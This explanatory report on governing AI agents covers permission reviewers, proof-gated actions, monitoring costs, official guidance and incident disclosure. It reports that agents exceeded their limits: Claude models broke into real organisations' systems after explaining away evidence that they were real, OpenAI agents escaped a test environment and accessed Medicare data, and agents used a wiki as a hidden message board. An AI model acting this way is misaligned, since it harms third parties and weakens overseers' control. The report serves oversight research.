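Anthropic also compared sessions from actual use in May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to let the company use their data. A model graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action. Harm counted as serious from 7 on a scale of 10, about the level of deleting rows from a production database. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated reviewer.

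These are percentages of flagged sessions, not of all sessions, so the gap between them could be misleading. If each group had 63 seriously harmful sessions, but the safety systems flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 automated ones, the rates would be 6.3% and 2.4%. The systems might flag more automated sessions because of blocked commands, even though those commands did no damage. Nothing shows that flagging worked this way, but readers can't rule it out from the published rates.

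People also chose which mode to use, since the reviewer wasn't yet the default. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an Anthropic article about customers, describes an engineer at the software company Gusto who uses the reviewer for most work but checks each tool call by hand when a session touches production systems. If many users do this, manual sessions will contain more serious harm simply because they include more dangerous work. There could also be an opposite bias, because people may use the reviewer for longer jobs with more opportunities for damage. The comparison fits Anthropic's claim, but the experiment is much stronger evidence because the person and the reviewer judged the same commands.

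### Rules that nobody stated

The reviewer does much worse when an action looks ordinary and is wrong only because of an unstated limit. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested the reviewers in Claude Code, Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code on 128 deliberately ambiguous maintenance tasks. One task was to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets. The answer key permitted deleting only the user's own files, but the request didn't mention ownership. The agent proposed deleting a colleague's files, and the reviewer approved.

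Claude Code's reviewer approved 13 of the 24 actions that went beyond the permitted scope and blocked 19 of the 52 that were within it. The reviewers in Codex and Qwen Code approved larger shares of the out-of-scope actions, 78 of 84 and 28 of 35 respectively. Across the three products, 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions broke a rule that appeared in neither the request nor the tool results, so even a perfectly attentive reviewer would have had no reason to block them except general caution about a vague request.

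Yang and colleagues then added a statement of the permitted scope to each request and had the reviewers judge the same actions again. Claude Code's miss rate fell from 67% in a repeat of the original test to 8%, and its rate of wrongly blocking permitted actions fell from 42% to 2%. Using a stronger model had not helped in Codex or Qwen Code, and it reduced misses in Claude Code only because the stronger model refused to give verdicts, which the product treats as blocks. When the agents redid the full tasks with the scope stated, they proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 runs. Much of the benefit may therefore come from telling the agent its limits, before any reviewer is involved.

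The added statements came from the answer key, so they were complete and correct. Real users would have to write their own, and some would forget the invoices. The tasks were also deliberately ambiguous, so the miss rates don't describe everyday use. Ji, Li and colleagues, who created the tasks, made the same point in April 2026 in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, which found that an earlier version of Claude Code's safeguards missed 81% of out-of-scope actions. This was partly because more than a third of the actions that changed something were edits to project files, which never went to the reviewer.

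The March analysis by Anthropic found a related weakness. In most of the misses it examined, the reviewer had recognised the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. "Clean up the PR", for example, doesn't authorise overwriting the shared history of the code. (A PR, or pull request, is a proposed set of changes to a codebase.)

A user can reduce this problem by stating limits in the conversation, because the reviewer treats "don't touch the invoices" as a reason to block. But the reviewer rereads the conversation at each check, so the limit can disappear when the harness condenses older messages. For anything that needs a guarantee, Anthropic recommends a fixed rule that restricts access in advance. The automated mode also nudges Claude to keep working without stopping to ask clarifying questions. That makes sense for an overnight job, but when a request is vague,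 asking what "old" includes is one of the few ways to find the missing rule before the agent acts.

### Who answers for an error

When an agent causes damage through an action nobody approved, responsibility still falls first on the person or organisation that gave it its task and access. The Gusto engineer whom Vorwerck interviewed said, "Ultimately, you're still responsible for what happens." A company whose agent emails the wrong customers can't reasonably excuse itself by saying that software approved the message. Anthropic is responsible for whether its reviewer works as described and whether it chose a sensible default. How much of the loss each would legally bear depends on their contract and where the damage occurred.

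Approval prompts were never a very good way to settle who is responsible for an agent's actions. Someone who approves a dangerous command in her sixtieth prompt of the morning has formally accepted it, but she had little chance of noticing the danger. Removing the prompt ends the pretence that she made an informed choice, but she may still be blamed, with even less opportunity to intervene.

It also matters whether the user chose automated review. Vonk (2026), in *Auto mode becomes the default in Claude Code*, had switched the reviewer on months earlier and accepted that any mistake would be the user's responsibility. Vonk notes that a default also applies to everyone who never thought about it. Anthropic's advice to review high-stakes changes personally only protects people who know the reviewer is on and can recognise a high-stakes change. In a company, an administrator may have made the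 choice for them, and should then share responsibility.

Some teams keep certain decisions for people. An engineering manager at Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, set the reviewer not to approve messages to other people, such as emails. Anthropic, by contrast, extended automated approval in November to decisions about which code changes are ready to join a shared project. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Ship* (2026) describes a system that applies a policy the team writes and stores with its code. Claude can approve routine changes if the policy allows it, and a person must approve the rest. A bad change may get through without anyone having read it, but the written policy shows what the team allowed Claude to approve.

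## The view that agents should be limited in advance and watched according to risk

A written policy of that kind still leaves Claude to judge whether a change is routine. *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (Salfeld-Nebgen, 2026) proposes taking that judgement away from AI models for actions with serious and lasting effects. The agent could plan however it liked, but an irreversible action would go through only if outside records showed that the action met fixed conditions. The argument draws on how institutions treat powerful people. Nobody monitors a doctor's reasoning while she chooses a drug, but to prescribe a controlled substance in the United States, she needs a verified patient record, a check for interactions with the patient's other drugs, and a valid registration with the Drug Enforcement Administration.

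### A prescription that needs proof

Suppose an AI agent in a clinic concludes that a patient needs a controlled painkiller. It cannot issue the prescription because it lacks the credentials. It must submit the proposed action to a separate program, which Salfeld-Nebgen calls the hub. The hub replies with a random identifier for this one request and a list of the proofs it requires.

The agent then contacts the patient-record system, the interaction-checking service and the DEA licence register. Each returns its finding with the identifier and an expiry time, all signed with its own cryptographic key. The agent can carry these proofs but can't forge or alter them, and it can't reuse a clearance from last week or from another patient.

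The hub checks the signatures, identifiers and expiry times, and then applies its rules. The interaction check must be clear, the licence must be valid and cover this class of drug, and the patient must be at least 18. For a patient transferred from elsewhere, the hub also needs a receipt for the release of their medical records. If anything is missing, the hub refuses the request. Otherwise it issues the prescription or gives the agent a narrow permission to do so, and records the decision in a log where later tampering would show.

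An automated reviewer can't do the same job by reading the request more carefully. A prescription can name a sensible drug at a sensible dose and still be dangerous because of something else the patient takes, which appears in the pharmacy's records but not in the conversation. In tests by Yang et al., the reviewers that approved deleting a colleague's files lacked the same kind of information. A rule requiring proof of ownership would have stopped the deletion, however vague the request was.

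Some duties begin only after an agent has permission to act. *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (Joshi, Finin and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype that lets an agent install software on a company machine but obliges it to notify the head of information security by a deadline, and raises an alarm if it doesn't. Checking a rule took less than 10 milliseconds in early measurements on one machine, so speed is no obstacle for simple rules. Gathering signed proofs from several services takes longer, and Salfeld-Nebgen would reserve it for high-stakes actions. The prototypes show that engineers can build such systems, but nobody has yet shown that using them reduces harm in clinics or companies.

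The hub also depends on people and records outside it. Someone must decide which actions need proof. A signature shows only that the interaction service gave an answer, which could be wrong, and the service can't check a drug that the patient never mentioned. Circumstances can change between the check and the prescription, although a short expiry time narrows the gap. Salfeld-Nebgen concedes that an agent could divide a harmful goal into steps that each pass the checks. A doctor can do something similar by writing a correct prescription for an improper purpose. Salfeld-Nebgen would add human review for unusual patterns.

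### Writing down what matters before the agent starts

Harm can also build up across acceptable steps without anyone intending it. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, imagine the head of a research group who lets an agent handle her correspondence, which runs to dozens of items an hour. Over a week the agent declines many meetings, each for a good reason, such as a slot already being taken. But students tend to ask at short notice, so most of the refusals fall on them. She cares about supervising her students and would have objected if she had seen the pattern. Approving every refusal herself would defeat the purpose of having the agent, but reviewing the totals afterwards might be too late for a student who needed help that week.

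Their argument starts from a philosophical account of control, in which a person controls a system only if a change in her reasons would change its behavior. Some of her reasons are close to the action, such as the clash in her diary, and others are more distant, such as her commitment to teaching. An agent can respond perfectly to the close reasons and still neglect the distant ones, because no single refusal seems to conflict with them. A human assistant would learn what she cares about through training and conversation. Baum and colleagues think she can't count on an agent to do this and therefore has to make her distant reasons explicit before it starts.

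Baum and colleagues call the resulting document a normative agenda. It states what the agent is for, what it may and may not do, what it should weigh when the rules don't settle a case, and when it must hand a decision back. The group leader might write that unpublished manuscripts are confidential, that supervision takes priority over press enquiries, and that the agent must ask before turning down the same student twice. She then regularly compares the agent's record with the agenda and revises the agenda. Baum and colleagues don't ask for a complete agenda at the first attempt, since nobody could write one, and the review is partly meant to show her which commitments she forgot to write down.

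The experiment by Yang and colleagues supports writing limits down, but not the whole proposal. The group leader has to discover her limits as she goes, and an instruction like "give students priority" is harder to apply than a list of files.

Baum and colleagues also argue that she must answer for harm within her role even if her agenda was reasonable and she reviewed it conscientiously. She answers by giving her reasons, and may then deserve no blame. The philosopher Shoemaker objects that people can't be answerable for a harm they had no opportunity to foresee. Baum and colleagues reply that she had an earlier opportunity to take precautions against that type of harm. Their reply works well for a confidential draft that leaks by an unforeseen route, because she knew that drafts could leak. It is less convincing when nobody had reason to consider that type of harm.

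A documented agenda could also create an illusion of control. An organisation might file the document, hold the scheduled reviews and change nothing. Baum and colleagues accept this risk and claim only that their framework makes empty oversight easier to recognise. They also accept that employers would have to provide the time and attention the reviews take. If an agent can't reliably follow an agenda in a high-risk setting, they think people should delay using it there.

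### Watching for failures nobody predicted

Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take*, object to relying on limits alone because limits set in advance can only reflect what people thought of in advance. They point to a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that Microsoft's safety testing had missed. It let an attacker steal a user's sensitive files by sending an email, without the user clicking on anything.

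The objection doesn't apply equally to every limit. A rule that lets an agent contact only three named websites blocks all the others, including ones that no designer has heard of. But such a rule fails when the permitted actions are harmful in combination. An email assistant has to read and send messages, and an attacker may need only those two abilities to cause harm.

Srikumar and Nguyen also base their case for monitoring on scale. They report that, among the tools agents use, the share that take actions, such as editing files, running code or moving money, rose from 27% in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. This category includes low-risk edits, such as correcting a typo in a draft, so the 65% isn't a measure of how much of what agents do is dangerous.

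Checking everything agents do is expensive. A bank that uses agents to take on new clients could record every model call, reasoning step and exchange between agents, but Srikumar and Nguyen think storing and processing the records would cost too much to be practical. The records may also be split among several companies. Automated checks add computing costs. Anthropic's classifiers, which look for policy violations in a model's output, at one point raised the cost of running the model by 23%. Someone must then judge what the checks flag. In the security centres where analysts already do this for computer networks, 71% of staff report burnout, and many of the thousands of daily alerts are false.

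Proponents of this view propose matching the monitoring to the risk. An agent that summarises meeting notes would get light monitoring, while one that checks loan applications for compliance would get much more. Within a deployment, a cheap check can cover everything and pass suspicious cases to an expensive one. Anthropic used this method to cut the overhead of its classifiers from 23% to about 1%. For a company that spends $1 million a year running its models, that would reduce the overhead from $230,000 to about $10,000.

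The savings may be smaller for agents. Anthropic's figures are for checks on what a model writes, and judging a long series of actions could cost more. The expensive check is also run only on what the cheap one flags. Srikumar and Nguyen mention that network engineers save money by sampling, for example by logging one data packet in every thousand. Sampling at that rate works well for measuring traffic, but it would miss a single disastrous action 99.9% of the time.

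Sorting agents by risk also requires foresight. In March 2026, an agent that Meta used internally exposed sensitive data for two hours before anyone caught it. A company could easily have classed an internal assistant as low risk. Tiered monitoring is therefore safer if every tier includes some basic checks, such as an alert when an agent opens data it has never used before.

### Forty minutes of review

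Risk tiers appeal to people because they reduce the time needed for human review. Suppose a company's agents take 10,000 actions a day and a person needs 30 seconds to review each one. Reviewing them all would take about 83 hours, or more than ten people working full-time. If 0.8% of the actions were irreversible, the share Anthropic found in its sample of tool calls, reviewing only those 80 would take 40 minutes.

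| What people review each day | Actions | Time per action | Total time |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Everything | 10,000 | 30 seconds | 83 hours 20 minutes |
| Irreversible actions only | 80 | 30 seconds | 40 minutes |
| Irreversible actions and false alarms | 179 | 30 seconds | about 1 hour 30 minutes |
| Irreversible actions, with longer checks | 80 | 5 minutes | 6 hours 40 minutes |

The 40-minute estimate assumes that software flags every irreversible action and nothing else. If it wrongly flags 1% of the other 9,920, reviewers get 99 false alarms, more than the 80 real cases. If it misses a tenth of the irreversible actions, eight go through every day without review. Thirty seconds may also be too short. Someone who has to open a customer's file before approving an email could need five minutes, and at that rate the 80 actions would fill most of a working day. That is still less than a tenth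 of the time needed to review all 10,000 actions for 30 seconds each.

The larger omission is harm that builds up from reversible steps. The group leader can undo any one of her agent's refusals by offering the student another time, so none of them would reach a reviewer. But if the refusals continue, the student will have gone without supervision by the end of term. Reversible steps can also combine quickly. An agent might move the invoices folder into a temporary directory, which anyone could reverse, but if the machine empties that directory every night, the invoices will be deleted.

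An action is reversible in practice only if someone notices it in time. This suggests spending some of the hours saved on looking for patterns across actions. A reviewer would see the secretary agent's bias within a few minutes in a weekly table of refused meetings by type of correspondent, but only if someone had thought to count students separately. Reviewers could use the agenda that Baum and colleagues propose to learn which patterns matter. Random samples of the remaining actions could reveal common problems that nobody had thought to count, though they would probably miss rare ones.

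### Letting agents earn autonomy

A company could also reduce its review work by relaxing review for agents that have performed well. The 2026 Singapore Consensus, to which more than 100 people from 13 countries contributed, sets priorities for AI safety research and has a companion report on managing agents. Principle 10 of the companion report calls for human decisions at defined points, chosen according to an action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity. People can approve actions beforehand, monitor them live, review them in batches or review them with help from AI. They can relax the approval requirements as an agent proves reliable, so that it earns autonomy rather than receiving it by default.

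Principle 10 doesn't specify how much reliability is enough, and it takes a long record to show that serious failures are rare. Suppose the company wants to be 95% confident that its agents make a serious mistake in fewer than one in 10,000 irreversible actions. If the true rate were exactly one in 10,000, the chance of seeing no serious mistakes in *n* independent actions would be (1 − 1/10,000)ⁿ, which falls to 5% at about *n* = 30,000. At 80 irreversible actions a day, the company would need 375 days without a serious mistake. One such mistake in that time would raise the requirement to about 47,000 actions, or more than a year and a half.

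Even then, agents that barely met the standard would make about three serious mistakes a year. That might be tolerable if the mistakes were badly worded emails to customers, but not if they were fatal prescriptions.

The calculation also assumes that reviewers notice every serious mistake. If they notice only half, the company needs 60,000 actions with no detected mistake to reach the same confidence. The record is much weaker evidence if the company changes the model or gives the agents harder work, such as debt collection after a year of flawless appointment reminders.

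Good performance can therefore justify relaxing approval for frequent actions whose mistakes do little harm and are easy to see, because evidence about them accumulates quickly. For rare and severe failures, a clean record is weak evidence unless it is very long. A company can learn faster by testing agents on deliberately difficult cases in a copy of its systems. It can also expand an agent's permissions in small steps, such as raising the refund it may grant from $50 to $100, to limit losses while evidence accumulates.

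Someone also has to decide on each increase in an agent's authority. Joshi and colleagues describe financial firms that introduced agents as aids to human decisions and then gradually removed confirmations and raised limits. Eventually the agents had the authority of a high-risk system but were still governed by the rules for a cautious pilot. According to an account they quote, no one had decided to give the agents that authority.

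### What officials ask of each party

Recent US guidance gives developers the most detailed technical recommendations. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, published in October 2026 by the US standards institute NIST and two security agencies, NSA and CISA, sets out ten voluntary practices, mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. (The agencies use "super intelligence" here as a general term for AI.) Under these practices, developers should give an agent only the access its task requires, state the task's limits in its instructions, and route any network access through a monitored gateway. They should also expect agents to frequently find and exploit weaknesses in these controls, and build ways to stop an agent quickly. After an incident, they should strengthen the containment before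 resuming the work, and notify the government.

Deployers have to decide what an agent may do in their own setting and who answers for it. The clearest current example is the June addendum to the Australian government's AI technical standard (Digital Transformation Agency, 2026). Government agencies must make a person accountable for what agents decide, even when a decision takes many steps without human involvement. They must also maintain human oversight, with people either taking part in decisions or watching and intervening when necessary. The Digital Transformation Agency lists human intervention for irreversible or high-risk actions as one way to do this.

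Australian agencies must also monitor agents continuously. The suggested measures include watching sequences of actions, which could catch harm that a check on irreversible actions misses. The Digital Transformation Agency also recommends a central "control tower" that shows which agents are running and what risks they pose. Before moving beyond early design or experiments, an agency must confirm that its data, governance and security suit the level of autonomy it plans to allow, though the standard leaves the agency to judge what is suitable.

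Public bodies have mostly taken on coordination and research. NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) began in February with plans to support industry-led standards, encourage shared protocols, and study how agents can prove their identity. NIST committed to producing voluntary guidelines and security tests, but not to approving agents before companies use them. It was still working on identity in late October, when Booth (2026) published *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*, the second post in a NIST series on the subject. The hub in the prescription example would need this kind of identity system, because it has to identify which agent is making a request and on whose behalf.

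Bank supervisors go further because they can examine how a bank uses agents. Joshi and colleagues note that joint US guidance from April 2026 on managing the risks of banks' models excluded generative AI and agents but left each bank responsible for governing them. The OCC (2026), which supervises national banks, has a separate framework for its examiners that covers human control of agents and includes an illustrative method for sorting them into risk tiers.

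Official bodies could also help with the shortage of evidence about rare failures. In *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information*, Riggs, Hamin and colleagues (2026) report that respondents to a US government request for comments on agent security wanted the government to provide practical guidance, promote standards and help organisations share information. If 100 companies each recorded 80 irreversible actions a day, together they would reach 30,000 in less than four days. The total would be informative only if the companies used similar agents for similar work and reported their failures honestly. NIST, NSA and CISA ask developers to define and score near-misses as well as incidents, which would add to the evidence. But compliance is voluntary, and a company that reports its failures may look less safe than one that does not.

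## The view that governing today's agents prepares for more autonomous ones

A shared record of failures and near-misses could help people supervise other agents as well as the ones that produced it. Some researchers see governing today's agents as preparation for agents that work longer, with less direction and more at stake. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) make this case explicitly in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, writing that work on the systems surrounding agents "can prepare society for the adoption of more advanced agents" and that their core ideas mostly don't depend on how an agent is built.

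They compare these systems to road safety. Driving lessons improve one driver, while traffic lights and licence plates work whoever is driving. Similarly, an arrangement outside the model may still work after a developer replaces the model with a more capable one.

According to a summary by the legal blog Inside Privacy, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) treats both unreliable agents and loss of control as risks from malfunction, and warns that greater autonomy makes it harder for people to intervene before harm occurs. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *When Autonomous AI Tests the Limits of Oversight* quotes Yoshua Bengio, one of the report's chairs: "Having AIs that are more autonomous means less oversight." If the problem grows gradually, early practice should help. But risks with a common source can still need different remedies, so the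 argument depends on what would carry over from governing today's agents. The main candidates are knowledge of how agents fail, technical infrastructure, institutions and the habits of organisations.

### Learning how agents fail

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) proposes that investigators look for causes in how developers built the system, the circumstances it worked in, and the mistakes it made. If hostile text on a web page leads an agent to send private data to a stranger, blocking that page changes the circumstances, while screening everything the agent reads changes the system. The lesson about screening is more likely to help with the next agent.

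Anthropic's experience in 2026 shows that the first explanation of a failure can be wrong. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had left a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then searched 141,006 of its own test runs and reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. The test instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a setup error had left the models connected. Anthropic judged this "closer to a harness and operational failure" than to an alignment failure, in which the models themselves behave in ways their developers didn't intend.

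Six weeks later, Anthropic revised its conclusion after its researchers had read the records more closely, examined the models' internal activity, and restarted the models partway through the incidents with altered evidence. It now said the models had reasoned in a biased way, explaining away signs that the systems were real, and had recklessly pursued the task when doing so could cause harm. In the incident that worried the company most, stronger hints that the environment was real barely changed the model's behavior, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic also said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said they were.

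The change matters because the two explanations need different remedies. Sealing the test environment would fix a setup error, but a tendency to discount unwelcome evidence could appear in any job where stopping means failing, including jobs that people give to later models. Anthropic found no single cause of the tendency in training, so the explanation is still incomplete.

The company also checked whether its monitors would have caught the first three incidents. A monitor that reads a model's reasoning after the event would have missed the most worrying one because the reasoning led it to classify the environment as simulated. Claude Code's automated reviewer, which doesn't receive the agent's explanations, would have blocked two of the three. Three cases are too few to rank the monitors, but they suggest a rule engineers could apply to later systems: at least one check should exclude the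 agent's account of what it is doing.

### Identity, records and a way to stop

Chan and colleagues propose giving each running copy of an agent an ID, which could link to the person or company responsible for it. Today, a shop could use the ID to find out who is responsible for a mistaken order. Later, if an agent divides a job among many agents of its own, IDs could help trace their actions back to the original agent.

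People might also trace an agent without registering every agent in advance. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) proposes planting distinctive text in what the agent reads, so that the company supplying the agent can search for that text and identify the owner. Detection was nearly perfect when nobody tried to evade it, and a second version of the text could still be detected after paraphrasing. The method needs the company's cooperation, so it would not help much in tracing an agent that someone runs entirely on their own computer.

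Investigators then need records of what the agent did. Ezell and colleagues want developers to keep activity logs, system documentation and information about the system's tools, and to give them to investigators on request. Public databases of AI incidents usually lack an agent's reasoning because companies contribute voluntarily and the material can be sensitive. Anthropic was able to correct its own explanation only because it had the agent's transcripts.

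But keeping records doesn't ensure that anyone looks at the right ones. Anthropic's first search missed a batch of transcripts that contained a fourth incident, from January. The company found the batch in August while assembling material for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. Software selected 9.2 million of them for Claude to review, and the review found no further cases as severe. A complete list of where agents run and where their records go would have helped in the first search. Such a list will be harder to compile when companies run many more agents.

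The fourth incident also showed a problem with stopping. According to SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident*, the model couldn't complete the exercise as intended and tried to abandon it, but a flaw in the test setup kept the session going, and the model went on to enter a third party's system. Discussions of oversight usually concern a person's ability to stop an agent, but an agent also needs a dependable way to end a task itself. That is easy to provide now, and it would matter more for an agent that works alone for weeks.

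Some infrastructure can wait, such as tools that enforce agreements between agents by holding a payment until both sides deliver. Chan and colleagues expect these to be most useful once agents can negotiate complex deals. Separate channels for agents' traffic may be more urgent. They would let an online service shut out agents during an incident while people kept using it. In 2025, Chan and colleagues thought agents' difficulty with websites designed for people would encourage developers to adopt these channels, but warned that the difficulty might soon disappear.

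### Who learns of an incident, and when

An incident report is more useful the sooner it reaches someone who can act. On 19 June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending gained access to non-public data in a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents tabled in parliament to reconstruct what happened next.

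| Stage | Dates | Days |
|---|---|---:|
| OpenAI finds and records the breach | 19 June to 12 August at the latest | up to 54 |
| OpenAI notifies the agency responsible for Medicare | 12 August to 10 September | at least 29 |
| The news reaches the prime minister's office | 10 to 19 September | 9 |

OpenAI sent its notice to an inbox for tips from the public, where staff first saw it about a day and a half later. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public later that month. He said no personal information was "believed to have been accessed at this stage", according to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026).

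Better monitoring could shorten the first delay, a duty to report could shorten the second, and a staffed contact point could shorten the third. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI gives a company five days from becoming aware of a serious cybersecurity breach to report it, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. A similar duty to notify Australia, starting on 12 August, would have brought the email forward by 24 days, but it would not have shortened the weeks before OpenAI noticed.

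The code also doesn't clearly cover misbehaviour that causes no measurable harm. For example, OpenAI's agents used an obscure German wiki as a message board. This doesn't fit neatly into the code's categories, but it could reveal how groups of agents behave. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published in September, set up a voluntary process for disclosing unexpected or concerning model behaviour, and came with six reports. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs told Infosecurity Magazine that detection has to come first: "You can't disclose what you can't see." About 18,000 messages had accumulated on the wiki before outside researchers worked out what was happening.

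Outside reviewers can notice weaknesses that a company has missed. In a March review of Anthropic's risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) warned that some misbehaviour might remain undetected. Months later, Anthropic found the January incident, which involved an early version of that model. METR had based its warning on milder misbehaviour and had not predicted a break-in, and it agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the model was very low. But it was right to doubt how well the company's assessment could detect misbehaviour.

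In September, Anthropic agreed to let METR investigate all four incidents, with access to staff and transcripts for an initial eight weeks. The Decoder reports that METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and, ideally, to let independent researchers investigate the most serious. In a June progress report, METR (2026) also argued that assessing a whole company periodically is more promising than assessing a single model at its public release. That approach could carry over well to more autonomous agents, because the most autonomous ones may work inside a company long before their release, if the company releases them at all.

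For now, companies largely decide how much outsiders see. beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reproduces the terms of the Hugging Face investigation, under which three investigators worked at OpenAI over a total of six days and OpenAI could redact their account. The investigators stated that, except where they noted otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. The arrangement produced useful information, but investigators who need a company's invitation have less power than those with a legal right to enter.

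Records kept on today's agents could also help with liability and insurance. Chan and colleagues suggest that records of which agents' proposed actions overseers reject most often could help insurers judge how reliable an agent is. An insurer could later charge more to cover an agent with a poor record, which would give its owner a reason to improve it even where no regulator requires it. The records wouldn't determine who should pay for a particular loss, though.

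### Habits inside companies

OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face incident led Anthropic to find failures of its own. Anthropic began its search two days after the disclosure and stopped its cybersecurity tests that same day, when it saw signs of unintended internet access. By the end of July it had managed to reach two of the affected organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

The company also paused some higher-risk training for several weeks. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes its work during the pauses, which included building software that blocks attempts to leave a test environment and alerts a person. Anthropic now asks outside testers to check that a test is sealed and that the task can be solved. It also asks them to write limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of claims ("You do not have internet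 access"), because a claim may be false. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* reports that OpenAI committed to a two-week pause in one kind of training, and that Anthropic has resumed most of its paused work under new safeguards.

The habit of stopping work and setting conditions for restarting it should remain useful with stronger models, but bad habits can persist too. More monitoring will not help much if busy staff learn to dismiss the warnings. During a month-long freeze in April, before the incidents came to light, Anthropic flagged more than a tenth of its training environments for problems such as broken tasks or opportunities to cheat. It also found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings from automated monitors as false alarms, which kept flawed environments in use for longer.

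### Tests without the usual safeguards

A sceptic can reply that these incidents reveal little about the agents people actually use. Companies often test models without the usual safeguards to find out what the models can do, and several of the incidents happened in such tests. Anthropic thinks the behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, and found that the safeguards on one of its released models would have blocked the first three incidents. MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026) summarises OpenAI's finding that monitors of its models' reasoning, which weren't running during the tests, would have alerted security staff more than a day before the Hugging Face breach.

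The sceptic is right that the incidents can't show how often agents in everyday use cause such harm. They are more relevant to preparation, because developers will also have to test more autonomous models before knowing what those models can do. Companies that remove safeguards for those tests need other protections in their place. The Medicare agent also lacked the safeguards of public models, but it was doing ordinary research, so the problem isn't confined to exercises in which people tell a model to attack something.

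The objection does weaken any claim proponents might make that the safeguards have been shown to work, because those safeguards were switched off. The evidence that they would have worked comes from analyses the companies did themselves after they knew what had gone wrong, and it concerns present models.

### Poor practices that become permanent

Early rules could also make later governance worse. Chan and colleagues give the example of the protocol that internet networks use to exchange routes for traffic, which doesn't verify the routes they announce. In 2008, a Pakistani internet provider trying to block YouTube within the country accidentally took it down worldwide. A version of the protocol that adds verification exists, but networks have been slow to adopt it, partly because switching brings little benefit until enough others switch too.

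The law could entrench approval prompts. Courts often judge negligence by the care they expect from a reasonable person or company in the same position. Chan and colleagues suggest that a record of the user's explicit approval could help establish who was responsible for a harmful action. If courts came to accept a prompt as reasonable care, companies would have a legal reason to keep showing prompts that nobody reads, and a company that replaced them with something better might seem to be taking less care.

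Certificates can fail in a similar way. TRUSTe, later renamed TrustARC, certified websites' privacy practices but often didn't do the checks it claimed to do. One study that Chan and colleagues cite found that websites with its certificate were significantly less trustworthy than those without. A certificate for agents could likewise attract the companies that most need to look safe.

Regulators could reduce this danger by requiring a result instead of a particular procedure. For example, a rule could require a company's oversight to catch a stated share of planted errors, and let the company choose between prompts, automated reviewers and other methods. The rule could also expire unless regulators renewed it after reviewing the evidence. Enforcing such a rule would cost more than checking that a prompt exists. But delaying all rules is also risky, because companies will settle on common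 practices anyway, and those may be just as hard to change.

### How to recognise preparation

Publishing frameworks, filing reports and reassigning engineers count as preparation only if they help people handle a more autonomous agent better than they otherwise would have. To check this, a company could oversee a newer agent with its existing monitors and procedures, run the planted-error test that Mitchell and colleagues propose, and time how quickly staff stop the agent. Outsiders could choose the errors, so that the company doesn't prepare only for those it already understands. The same test could also show whether an affected organisation can trace the agent to its owner.

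Anthropic has some evidence of improvement on a known problem. In a simulation based on the most worrying incident, the model involved, Claude Mythos 5, was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. But the newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about what they would do in a real one. Finding a serious new kind of failure in testing before release would be more convincing evidence. Anthropic's tests did not reveal that the misalignment in the 2026 incidents was so severe.

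The time from an incident to a useful warning is a better measure of institutions than the number of reports, which can rise because agents misbehave more or because companies detect more. It would be real progress if the government learned of the next breach like Australia's in five days instead of 92. To check company habits, an auditor could reopen a sample of the alarms that staff had dismissed and count how many were correct. Even good results with the next generation of agents would not show whether the same methods would work on much more capable ones.

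## The view that more autonomous AI poses a different problem

Some critics doubt that governing today's agents teaches people much about governing more autonomous AI. Their three main arguments rest on conflicting predictions. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think AI will remain a tool that people control by familiar means, so nobody needs to prepare now for a stranger kind of AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, a research institute that warns of extinction from AI, expect that stranger kind to arrive and think methods tested on weaker systems will fail on it. Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of brain-like AI, expects it to come from a design that present rules barely cover.

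A government couldn't act on all of these views at once. For example, it might consider limiting which models companies may release. Narayanan and Kapoor think the harms of such limits outweigh the benefits, Yudkowsky thinks they would only delay a catastrophe, and Byrnes thinks regulators would be focusing on the wrong kind of AI.

### Agents as ordinary technology

Narayanan and Kapoor set out their view in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that Columbia University's Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They call AI "normal" because they see it as a tool that people can and should keep control of, without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. The word doesn't imply that AI is unimportant, since they also count electricity and the internet as normal.

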